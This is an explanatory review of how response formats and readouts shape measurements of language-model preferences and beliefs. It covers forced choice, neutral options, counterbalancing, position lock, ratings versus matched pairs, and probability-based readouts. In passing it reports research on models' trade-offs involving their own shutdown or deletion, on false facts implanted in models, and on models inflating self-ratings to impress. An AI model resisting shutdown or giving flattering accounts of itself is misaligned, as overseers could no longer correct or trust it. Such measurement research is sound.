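# Choosing response formats and readouts when measuring language model preferences and beliefs

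## What response formats and readouts are

A language model is a program that predicts what text comes next after a given text. To find out what such a model prefers or believes, researchers ask it questions. Each question has a response format, which is the form the answer must take, such as a choice between two options, a rating, or free text. Researchers also need a readout, which is the rule that turns the model's output or internal state into a number or a verdict. The choice of format or readout can change the result. Two teams can put the same question to the same model and report different preferences because only one of them allowed the answer "neither", or because one counted written answers while the other compared probabilities.

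How much the format matters varies from case to case. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reviews work on forced choice, where the model must pick one of the offered options and cannot abstain. It concludes that forced choice alters the answers, but that findings conflict on the direction of the effect. By contrast, *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios, once with a three-way choice between strategies for handling emotion and once with a rating of each strategy from 1 to 5. The pattern of results was largely the same in both formats. So nobody can tell in advance whether a given result will depend on its format, and how a model arrives at an answer helps explain why.

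### From scores to an answer

Models handle text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all.

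Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which sum to about 7.5. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. The probability of "that" can therefore fall from 0.08 to 0.05 even if its logit doesn't change.

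The model still has to produce one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which here is "all". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" turns up in about 44 draws out of 100. Most practical systems sample, and they adjust the probabilities by dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are nearly equally likely, at 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23.

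Temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by probability, but it does change the percentages a researcher gets by counting sampled answers. Under greedy decoding, an answer that appears in 100% of trials shows which token was most probable, but not how close the runner-up was.

A model produces a longer answer by repeating the same step for each token. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model puts a high probability on "Charles". Once it has produced that token, it adds it to the text and computes new probabilities, and "Darwin" should now be the most likely token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

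A written answer is one that the researcher extracts from text the model has generated. A scored answer is one that the researcher reads from the probabilities of specified tokens or strings, so the model need not generate any text. For example, Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify the sentiment of a sentence by ending the prompt just before the verdict and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is more probable as the next token. This comparison ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so it selects one of the two words even if the model would have written "hard to determine".

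### One question in four forms

Take the question "Which animal do you prefer?" and suppose that the researcher is interested in owls.

With two options, the prompt might ask "Which do you prefer, owls or dogs?" and require a one-word reply. The readout could be the share of 100 sampled replies that name owls, or a comparison of the probabilities of "owls" and "dogs" as the next token. Either readout covers only owls and dogs, not other animals such as cats. The format also gives the model no way to express indifference, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that many models are neutral when a format offers "equal preference" or "depends".

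With a rating, the researcher asks about one animal at a time, for example "How much do you like owls, from 1 to 5?" Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.3 on the digit 3, 0.5 on 4 and 0.2 on 5. Greedy decoding gives a rating of 4, while the probability-weighted average is 3.9. If training moved some probability from 3 to 5, the average would rise but the greedy answer could stay at 4. Ratings allow ties, and the researcher must also ask about dogs to compare the two animals.

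In the free-text format, the model sees the question without a list of animals. It might reply, "I don't have preferences the way people do, but owls are fascinating." The researcher must decide whether to count this as a vote for owls, a refusal, or missing data. The readout here is the coding rule for that decision, which a human reader, a keyword search or a second language model can apply. The measured share of answers favoring owls depends on that rule.

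Finally, the researcher may want a ranking of, say, 50 animals. The researcher can list the animals in the prompt and ask the model to put them in order, which makes ranking the response format. Another way is to ask the open question, compute the probability of each of the 50 names as the answer, and sort the names by probability. In that case the model never sees a list, and the ranking is part of the readout. A report that mentions only "the model's ranking" doesn't show which method was used.

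The same model could choose owls over dogs in 70% of trials, rate both at 4, name dolphins in a free-form response, and rank owls twelfth out of 50. These results don't contradict each other because they measure different things, although each could appear in an abstract as "the model's preference for owls".

An instrument is the complete measuring procedure, made up of the prompt, the response format, the readout and the scoring rule. Changing the prompt's wording therefore changes the instrument, even when the format and the readout stay fixed. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 versions. They put each version to five models for 200 pairs of first names, in both orders, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per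 model. They did the same for numbers and invented city names. The wording changed the strength of many preferences and sometimes reversed them. When one version asked which name the model would "put first", Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the name that came first in the alphabet. That wording had arguably turned the question into one about sorting. The researchers could find no obvious reason in the wording for most of the other differences. The order of the names also affected the answers. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name listed first in 82% of comparisons, while the other four models did so in 51% to 57%.

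### "Preference" and "belief" as working terms

Studies of this kind usually use operational definitions, which define a word by the procedure that measures it. Blumer and colleagues define a preference as a win rate, the share of comparisons that items with some feature win against items without it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define preferences as "stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks". They use the word descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences.

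Their design also separates stated from revealed preference. A stated preference is what a model answers when asked what it would prefer. To measure revealed preferences, Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the chosen one. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Models were generally more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) instead defines a revealed preference as the principle that governs a model's choices in specific, detailed scenarios, as opposed to the principle it claims to follow. Wang and colleagues object that those scenarios were still hypothetical, so the model's choice had no consequences for it. The objection seems right, but in practice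 "revealed preference" refers to different procedures in different papers.

The definition requires a preference to be stable, which a study has to check. One check looks for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and then C over A. Wang and colleagues found that cycles were rarer in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models, for choices between questions to answer). Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, found much less coherence when they gave eight models trade-offs that involved, among other things, shutdown, deletion and loss of computing power. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario type showed what they count as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The two studies used different choices, one with real tasks and the other with largely hypothetical stakes, so neither refutes the other. But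 observing that a model picks A over B on one occasion does not establish that it has a stable preference.

Belief also has to be distinguished from imagining. A model writing a story can represent the sentence "Paris is in Spain", but nobody would count that as a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) draws the distinction by the standard of correctness, since a belief is correct if it is true and imagining has no such standard. Researchers have tried to measure this distinction in two ways.

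Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. They treat its degree of belief about each case as a single hidden number, which they estimate from some of the model's answers and use to predict the others. The cases came from kidney disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments, with 500 cases per domain and 16 prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability or a rating, and others asked for a decision, sometimes in the form of a bet. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance would give 50%. A single question asking for a probability captured over 90% of this predictive power in the best models and considerably less in weak ones. Weak models also made different decisions under framings that should have been equivalent,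 and often acted only at a higher probability when the action was a bet.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead set standards for representations inside the model. They require a representation to be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. They doubted that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that doubt for the strongest models, at least for one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions. Those results do not show what happens inside the model, since a number that predicts a model's answers well need not correspond to any one thing in the model's activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer).

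### What a study may claim

Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that the amount of evidence a study needs should depend on the type of claim it makes. A check that suffices for using a model as a tool, such as for sorting survey comments, does not support a claim about the model's psychology. Lin cites a test of reasoning about other people's false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. For preferences and beliefs, at least five types of claim are worth distinguishing.

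| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers A to B | Repeated comparisons of A and B, in both orders and several wordings | One prompt in one order |
| The model prefers A to most things | A's position in a large set of alternatives | A win over one rival |
| Training moved the model towards A | The same instrument before and after training, with a comparison model that had similar training without the material about A | A strong preference for A after training |
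| The model will say A to a user | Written answers to realistic prompts, at the sampling settings in use | A high probability for A among a few specified tokens |
| The model represents A as true internally | A signal for truth in the activations, and a change in behaviour when researchers alter that signal | The written answer "true" |

A preference that a researcher finds in a trained model may have existed before the training, so finding it does not show that the training caused it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test where the preferences in their study came from, because they had no access to the models as they were before the later stages of training. The comparison model in the table addresses a related problem, which is that extra training of any kind can shift a model's answers. Without a comparison, the researcher might attribute a change to the material about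 owls when a text about gardening would have produced it too.

A model's answer to a user depends on all the text it is given, including the system prompt, an instruction that the operator places before the user's words. The answer also depends on the tokens the model generates after the first one. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the option with the highest first-token probability often differed from the answer the model then wrote. This happened more often in models that follow instructions poorly.

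In the last row, A has to be a statement, because "owls" cannot be true or false. Researchers usually look for the signal with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein also require evidence that the model uses the information, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which studies false facts that researchers have implanted in models, therefore tests both the models' internal representations and their behaviour.

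In a confirmatory analysis, researchers test one of these claims using a prediction and a measure they fixed before seeing the data, preferably in a dated public record called a pre-registration. In an exploratory analysis, they search the data for patterns, and any claim this suggests still needs to be tested on new data.

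## Choosing which answers the model may give

A researcher who asks a model "Which do you prefer, owls or dogs?" and accepts only those two words will nearly always get one of them. A model that answers "owls" may prefer owls, but it may also be indifferent or unsure, or it might have declined to answer if the prompt had allowed it. A forced choice records all of these cases as a preference for owls.

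### Votes without a preference

There is good evidence that indifferent models don't split their choices evenly when they must pick one of two options, so a result of 50% can't be assumed to mark "no preference". Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, described a user to a model and asked which of two options that user would choose. A typical description gave the user's attitude to risk and said that the user had no consistent leaning in colour. The question might then be about two phone cases that differed only in colour, vivid tangerine or muted pewter. The split between the colours should stay the same when the user changes from risk-seeking to risk-averse. Yet that change moved the choice probabilities by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 scenarios, depending on which of five models was answering. When the description gave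 a definite preference about the second attribute (colour, in this example), at most 3.6% of scenarios moved that much.

The models had understood the description. In 515 of 800 further comparisons, a model correctly reported the user's neutrality at least 90% of the time and still shifted its choices by more than 15 points. In a related experiment, the models chose between two investment funds with brochures in different colours, and the researchers told them in the prompt that the colours were random. Averaged over five models, the effect of the user's risk attitude on choosing the volatile fund was 0.950 when that fund had the vivid brochure and 0.695 when the researchers swapped the colours. Three of the five models accounted for the gap. Ren and colleagues studied simulated users, and a model's own indifference might work differently, but their results are a reason not to assume that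 choices made without a preference are random.

Refusals can also disappear when the model is queried through different software or with a different system prompt. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas that no rule or law settles and asked for a single letter in reply. When queried directly through its API, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 74 of 720 trials, for example because a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. Through Anthropic's command-line client, it made a choice in all 720 trials, and those choices would have seemed willing to anyone who used only the client. When the researchers added a generic system prompt for software agents to the direct queries, refusals fell from 85 in 720 trials to none.

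In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of about 40 replies to one dilemma, with answers such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The answer-extraction program at first accepted an A or a B anywhere in the reply, so it counted these replies as votes. Won and colleagues found the error because they had kept the raw text, and they changed the rule to count only replies that begin with the letter.

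### Allowing "equal" and "depends"

An expanded choice adds answers such as "equal preference" or "it depends". Researchers often ask whether the values a model endorses in the abstract predict its choices in concrete situations, and *Mind the Gap* tests how adding these answers affects the result. Mahajan and colleagues compared 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

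The model's stated preferences come from asking it which of two values should take priority, for every pair, in both orders and in five wordings. Its revealed preferences come from 3,000 dilemmas in which it chooses between two actions. Another model labelled each action beforehand with the values that support it, and human annotators checked the labels. Choosing an action counts as a win for its values and a loss for the values behind the other action. Each procedure ranks the values from 1 to 16. The stated ranking uses win rates, and the revealed ranking uses Elo ratings, a method from chess that fits a strength score to wins and losses.

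The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. They did this under three protocols. For the 16 models with a published capability score, they also checked whether more capable models had higher correlations.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings | Association with capability |
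|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B | −0.2 |
| Expanded choice | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B | 0.58 |
| Expanded choice | Expanded choice | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Models often gave neutral answers. For stated preferences, the share of "equal" and "depends" answers ranged from 48.2% in the most decisive model to 100%. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models still mostly chose one of the two actions, while small Mistral models gave a neutral answer nearly every time. The researchers excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers from the correlations because almost no other answers remained to rank.

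Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before computing either ranking. They think the correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.7 because the neutral options filter out comparisons on which the model has no firm view, so the remaining answers better reflect its values. This is plausible, because forced answers to near-ties depend heavily on wording and order, and removing that noise from one ranking should raise its correlation with another.

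But dropping the neutral answers also changes which comparisons count toward each value's win rate. Suppose a model under forced choice consistently picks truthfulness over privacy, privacy over care, and care over creativity. Their win rates are 100%, 67%, 33% and 0%. Now suppose the model may also answer "depends", and does so whenever care is compared with truthfulness or privacy. Once those answers are dropped, care's only remaining comparison is a win over creativity, so its win rate rises to 100%. Privacy still loses to truthfulness and beats creativity, so its win rate falls to 50%. Care now ranks above privacy, although the model never chose care over privacy in either format.

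A change of this kind could raise or lower the correlation with revealed preferences. One could measure its effect by recomputing the ranking from the forced answers, using only the pairs on which the model was decisive in the expanded format. If the correlation rises to about 0.7, the selection of pairs explains the improvement. If it stays near 0.2, the extra options must also have changed the answers on the remaining pairs. Dropping the same number of pairs at random would show the effect of simply having fewer pairs. Mahajan and colleagues report neither check. The wording may also have changed along with the options, because their forced-choice baseline reproduces an earlier protocol with questions such as which value is "more important to uphold", while the expanded prompts ask which value should take priority when the two conflict.

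Similarly, the collapse to a near-zero correlation in the last row of the table doesn't show that models act against their stated values. If weak preferences were the only problem, filtering them out of the dilemmas as well should have raised the correlation further. More likely, too few answers survived the filter, at least in the most neutral models. At 90% neutrality, about 300 of the 3,000 dilemmas would still count, but at 98% only 60 would. A ranking of all 16 values based on so few answers is mostly noise, which would pull the correlation toward zero. The Llama models can help test this explanation because they stayed decisive in the dilemmas. If thin data caused the collapse, their correlations should have fallen less than those of the other models.

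The association with capability is less certain than it may look in the table. The value of 0.58 is statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.02), but the ordinary Pearson correlation for the same 16 models is 0.42, which is not (p = 0.11). The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt and told the model to follow it strictly in the dilemmas. This rarely raised a model's correlation and often lowered it, most consistently in the Claude models. One possible reason is that models see different values in an action from those on its label, in which case even a model that followed its ranking would score badly.

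A model that answers "equal" reports indifference, while one that answers "depends" may have strong preferences that vary with the situation. Instead of dropping "equal" answers, researchers can count each one as half a win for each side, which keeps every comparison but produces many ties. Mahajan and colleagues rejected this because the ties would prevent the dense ranking they needed, but they conclude that future studies should model neutrality instead of discarding it.

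A neutral answer also doesn't prove that the model is neutral. When Ren and colleagues added an indifference option, the unwanted shifts often remained. In OLMo-2-32B, the option instead cut the effect of the user's stated risk attitude on questions about risk to between 13% and 29% of its former size. The model was choosing "indifferent" on behalf of users even though the prompt stated their preference.

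### Order, labels and counterbalancing

The order of the options affects the answer, as it did when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between first names, and the labels can have a separate effect. *GYROval* reviews experiments by Zheng and colleagues on older models, with 1,000 four-option questions balanced across the letters. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo leaned towards C, at 32.3%. Moving the letters to other positions changed little, but removing them reduced a measure of the imbalance in GPT-3.5 from 5.5 to 1.0. So the bias in these models came mainly from the letters and less from the positions. If A always comes first in a two-option question, researchers can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position.

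The standard remedy is to counterbalance by asking the question in both orders and averaging the results. Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to put each option in each position once. For a fixed number of samples, counterbalancing usually works better than repeating the question in one order. Wang and colleagues, whose work *GYROval* also summarises, compared the two approaches when GPT-4 acted as a judge of other models' answers. Six samples in one order gave 60.9% agreement with the reference verdicts, and three samples in each of two orders gave 62.5% at the same price. For ChatGPT the figures were 55.6% and 58.7%, so the gains were small for both models.

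However, averaging can hide information. Suppose a researcher asks three models to choose between owls and dogs, listing owls first in half the trials.

| Model | Chooses owls when listed first | Chooses owls when listed second | Average | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Prefers owls, with a pull towards the first option | 100% | 60% | 80% | 40 |

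The average is the usual estimate of preference, but it is identical for the first two models. Only the difference between the orders distinguishes them. Researchers can solve this problem by publishing both columns, or the average with the difference, since they already have the data.

Sampling matters because greedy decoding hides how close the runner-up was. A model that puts only 51% on option A in both orders looks the same as one that puts 99% on it. A model that always picks the first option might be indifferent and use position to break the tie, as a person might take the nearer of two identical cups. The pattern shows only that the answers contain no information about owls and dogs.

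Won and colleagues found this pattern in current models and call it position lock. They collected 40 answers per model for each dilemma, 20 in each order, and computed *P*, the share of answers that chose one designated side. Their concentration index is the average of 2 × |*P* − 0.5| over the 18 dilemmas. It is 1 if the model always picks the same side of every dilemma and 0 if every dilemma splits evenly. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials of each order, so *P* was 0.5 and the dilemma added nothing to the index. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, so its *P* was 0.93 and the dilemma contributed 0.86.

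The researchers counted a dilemma as locked if the majority letter was the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. These three models had the lowest scores on the concentration index, at 0.06, 0.34 and 0.48, so someone reading only the index would have called them neutral. Across the nine models, the correlation between locked share and concentration was −0.986, but Won and colleagues point out that most of this follows from how the index is calculated, since a locked dilemma adds almost nothing to it.

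Some apparent locks occur by chance. If a model picks A or B at random with equal probability, 20 times in each order, each letter has a 0.412 chance of a majority, and the chance of a tie is 0.176. The probability that both orders have the same majority letter is therefore 2 × 0.412², or 0.339, so about 6 dilemmas in 18 would show this by chance. DeepSeek's 18 locks and Opus's 11 are well above that. Sonnet's 9 could be chance, and the researchers draw no conclusion about it.

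The strongest evidence comes from asking the same models again under other conditions. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas through the command-line client, 39% through the direct interface and 22% when it could reason before answering. Its concentration in the same three conditions was 0.34, 0.66 and 0.64, so the change of client produced the whole rise in concentration, and reasoning then reduced the lock further. When DeepSeek could reason, its locked share fell from 100% to 22% and its concentration rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Won and colleagues are right not to treat the higher values as the models' true commitment, because reasoning may create a preference as well as express one. But the comparison does rule out reading the low values as neutrality.

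They recommend reporting the locked share next to every concentration figure, comparing it with the chance level, and giving separate results for the dilemmas that were not locked. On the 7 dilemmas where Opus followed the content, its concentration was 0.62. Locking affects comparisons of direction less, because a locked model scores 0.5 and cannot fall clearly on the opposite side from another model.

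Averaging can also hide the effect of an experiment. If training makes a model choose owls 30 percentage points more often when they come first and 30 points less often when they come second, the average doesn't change. Ren and colleagues avoid this by measuring the size of the shift within each order and then averaging. In their investment experiment, counterbalancing the brochure colours cancelled much of the colour effect, but in four of the five models the estimated effect of risk attitude was still less than 90% of its size without any colours.

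### Forced choice or ratings

A Likert rating is a score on a scale of agreement, such as 1 to 5. Its weakness is that a model can give itself a flattering score on every item, just as a job applicant might claim to be diligent, calm, warm and curious.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured this tendency in nine models. Each model played 50 invented people with known scores on the Big Five personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness). It filled in two versions of a questionnaire. In one, it rated 60 statements from 1 to 7. In the other, it saw the same statements in 30 pairs and marked on a 1 to 7 scale which statement described the person better. It completed each version twice, once told to be honest and once told to make a really good impression. The researchers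 matched the statements in each pair for social desirability, with a gap of at most 0.18 on a nine-point scale, so that neither answer looked better.

Pairs need their own scoring method. If each answer adds a point to one of two traits, the 30 pairs always produce 30 points in total, and nobody can score high on every trait. Okada and colleagues instead fitted a model in which each statement has a hidden appeal that depends on the person's level of the trait it measures. The answer depends on the appeal of the right-hand statement minus that of the left-hand one, divided by √2. This puts scores from pairs and ratings on comparable scales.

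With ratings, the instruction to impress moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and the shifts were large. With matched pairs, the shifts were much smaller and often close to zero. The pairs were somewhat less accurate at recovering the known personalities, although most correlations with the true scores stayed at 0.50 or above. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pairs, which produced only 30 answers instead of 60. The result does not show that forced choice alone reduces the shifts. Much of the reduction came from the matching, since an unmatched pair still lets the model pick the nicer statement. The seven-point scale also has a midpoint, so the model could avoid choosing.

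Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, also favour forced choice. Across six models, they found that it separated the models' personality scores better than ratings did and was less sensitive to temperature. Better separation doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, though, because a forced choice records a slight preference the same way as a strong one. This can exaggerate small differences between models as well as reveal real ones.

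In other cases the format makes little difference. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, more conscientious characters favored deep acting, which means changing how they felt before responding. The correlation was 0.60 with a three-way choice and 0.63 with ratings. For emotional stability, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.50. Every significant correlation kept its direction, but some weak ones changed sign. For instance, more agreeable characters chose to fake an emotion less often (−0.28) but rated faking higher (0.12).

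This may be because shares of a three-way choice must add up to 100%, so any gain for one strategy must come from the others. Ratings have no such limit, and agreeable characters tended to rate all three strategies higher. None of these weak correlations was significant, so this explanation is a guess. But it suggests that, in general, strong associations are likely to remain when ratings replace choices, while weak ones may not.

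Research on people suggests the same. Joubert, Inceoglu and colleagues, in *A comparison of the psychometric properties of the forced choice and Likert…*, gave both versions of a personality questionnaire to 349 people on training courses. They found largely equivalent data structures after scoring the forced-choice answers with a suitable statistical model. It is uncertain whether this carries over to language models, which can answer B to every question regardless of content, as people rarely do.

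### Open answers and the case of TruthfulQA

In 2024 Röttger and colleagues published an influential critique of studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that asks how far they agree with political statements and has no neutral answer. According to Won and colleagues' summary, models gave substantively different answers when they were not forced into multiple choice. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice, and could change when the question was paraphrased. *Mind the Gap* continues this work by studying neutral options, and the position-lock study does so by studying the means of access.

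Other studies reached different conclusions about what open answers would show. According to *GYROval*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers became closer to random after correction for order and label effects, which suggests that much of the apparent opinion came from the format. By contrast, Kabir and colleagues found that effects for cultural values grew stronger without closed options, while Moore and colleagues found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent. The STONIC study compared a values questionnaire with free-text responses to situations in the same models and found a median rank correlation of only 0.04 across 14 models. These studies differ in topic, models and coding rules, so they don't give a single estimate of how far closed questions distort the answers.

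Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple choice is poorly suited to subjective questions and to the ways people use models. They recommend having models construct and explain their answers. This is a good argument when measuring preferences, although researchers would still need a rule for coding the explanations.

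TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat popular misconceptions, instead reduced the number of answers. Its original multiple-choice versions listed several answers per question. In 2025 TruthfulQA added a version with only two, the best true answer and the best false one, and recommended it over the older versions. The concern was that the false answers in a longer list often resembled one another, so a model could pick out the true answer as the odd one out without knowing the facts. TruthfulQA also reported that existing models scored much the same on the old and new versions, so the change guarded against a possible shortcut but did not overturn past results.

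When a question has a correct answer, extra options can give it away, which is a reason to offer only two. That reason doesn't justify removing "equal" from a question about preferences, because "equal" may be the accurate answer. A model can also score 50% on average on a two-option test by guessing, and the order of the options still needs to be randomized or balanced.

### Two options, more options, or a way to abstain

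Offering only two options, with no neutral answer, suits studies of the direction of a preference or how it changes. When testing whether training moved a model from dogs towards owls, a neutral option could hide the change, since a model that goes from slightly favouring dogs to slightly favouring owls may answer "equal" both times. Two options also suit rankings of many items, which need decisive answers to most comparisons. A researcher who uses this format has to show results for each order of the options and avoid describing every win as a preference.

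A study that claims a model has a preference at all needs extra options, because a format without "equal" cannot produce evidence that it has none. "Equal" and "depends" should be offered and counted separately. Researchers should also decide how to score these answers before seeing the results, since dropping them and counting them as half a win can produce different rankings from the same data.

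Letting the model abstain matters most when the claim is about what users will see. If a model refuses a tenth of the time in ordinary use, a forced choice assigns it preferences it does not have in those cases. Even in a forced format, the answer parser should have a category for refusals, so that it records them as missing answers.

If resources allow, the researcher can test the same pairs with and without an "equal" option. If the model picks owls in both orders and still picks them when "equal" is available, that is good evidence of a preference. If it picks owls in both orders but switches to "equal" when it can, it may have a weak preference, or it may be choosing the neutral answer out of habit. If its forced choice depends on the position of the options, the result gives no evidence of a preference about owls, whatever the average over the two orders.

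## Comparing two answers or ranking the full list

Suppose a researcher asks a model the open question "What is your favorite animal?" before and after training it on texts about owls. Each time, the researcher computes the probabilities of five one-word answers. The numbers are fictional, and the model gives only these five answers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Answer | Before training | After training | After ÷ before |
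|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Fox | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Owl | 0.06 | 0.18 | 3.00 |
| Eagle | 0.04 | 0.14 | 3.50 |

Owl's probability tripled, and owl rose from fourth place to third. Its probability increased relative to dog's but fell slightly relative to eagle's. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "dog" both before and after training, so there appears to be no change. A paper could present any of these results as the effect of the training.

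### Raw probability, share, margin and rank

The raw probability of an answer is the probability that the model gives it, here 0.06 and then 0.18 for owl. Its full-list rank is its position when the researcher sorts all the candidates by probability. The two-candidate share and the margin instead compare owl with a single rival:

share = *p*(owl) / (*p*(owl) + *p*(rival))

margin = ln *p*(owl) − ln *p*(rival)

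The share is a function of the margin. Dividing the top and bottom of the share by *p*(owl) gives 1 / (1 + *p*(rival)/*p*(owl)), and the ratio of the two probabilities in that expression equals *e* to the power of minus the margin. So:

share = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−margin))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a number between 0 and 1. A margin of 0 gives a share of 0.5.

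| Rival | Owl's share before | Owl's share after | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.11 | 0.31 | −2.12 | −0.80 |
| Cat | 0.17 | 0.42 | −1.61 | −0.33 |
| Fox | 0.38 | 0.86 | −0.51 | 1.79 |
| Eagle | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Multiplying both probabilities by the same number doesn't change the share or the margin. If training had tripled the probability of eagle as well as owl, owl's share against eagle would have stayed at 0.60. For one-token answers, the sum in the softmax formula also cancels, so the margin is the difference between the two logits. Researchers who alter a model's activations also often use this number, which they call the logit difference.

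For a single prompt, the share and the margin always move in the same direction, but their averages over several prompts can move in opposite directions. Suppose owl's share rises from 0.50 to 0.60 on one prompt and falls from 0.02 to 0.01 on another. The average share rises from 0.26 to 0.305. The margin rises by 0.41 on the first prompt and falls by 0.70 on the second, so the average margin falls. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so halving a tiny share barely changes the average share but greatly changes the average margin. Researchers who average over prompts should therefore report which of the two they averaged.

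### What each readout misses

A share against one rival leaves out all the other answers. It can also rise just because the rival's probability fell. If owl had stayed at 0.06 while fox dropped to 0.03, owl's share against fox would still have risen from 0.38 to 0.67. The share also doesn't show how likely the two answers are. It is 0.60 whether their probabilities are 0.06 and 0.04 or 0.0006 and 0.0004.

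The best rival depends on the question. Eagle is a good rival for testing whether the texts had an effect specific to owls, because a general drift towards birds would raise both animals and cancel out. The fall from 0.60 to 0.56 suggests that the training favoured birds, or birds of prey, rather than owls in particular. Dog is better for testing whether owl is catching up with the model's usual answer. Neither comparison shows how owl ranks among animals in general.

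The rank does show that, but it doesn't show how far apart the probabilities are. After training, owl would be third with any probability between eagle's 0.14 and cat's 0.25. Owl could also have reached third place without gaining any probability, if fox had dropped below 0.06 and dog had gained what fox lost.

Raw probability is closest to what a user would see, but it also depends on how likely the model is to write something else. If training led the model to begin half of its replies with "I don't have preferences", the probability of every animal as the first word would halve, while the margins and ranks stayed the same. Raw probability can also rise without a change in preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* to study subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that do not mention it.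 They compared each trained model with a control trained the same way on data from a model without the trait. They also checked the animal's probability after arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be an odd next word. If "owl" becomes more likely there too, the training has made the word more likely in general, and a preference is not the best explanation.

### Answers of several tokens

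The example assumed that every answer is one token. Longer answers tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one.

Scoring only the first token avoids the problem, but it can't separate answers that begin with the same token, as "red panda" and "red fox" may. Dividing the total log-probability by the number of tokens can rank a less likely answer first. Suppose "owl" is one token with a probability of 0.06, while "snow leopard" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.02 and, after "snow", 0.90. The model is more than three times as likely to answer "owl" (0.06 against 0.018). But the average log-probability per token is −2.81 for "owl" and −2.01 for "snow leopard", so averaging puts the snow leopard ahead. The second token scores well only because little else is likely to follow "snow".

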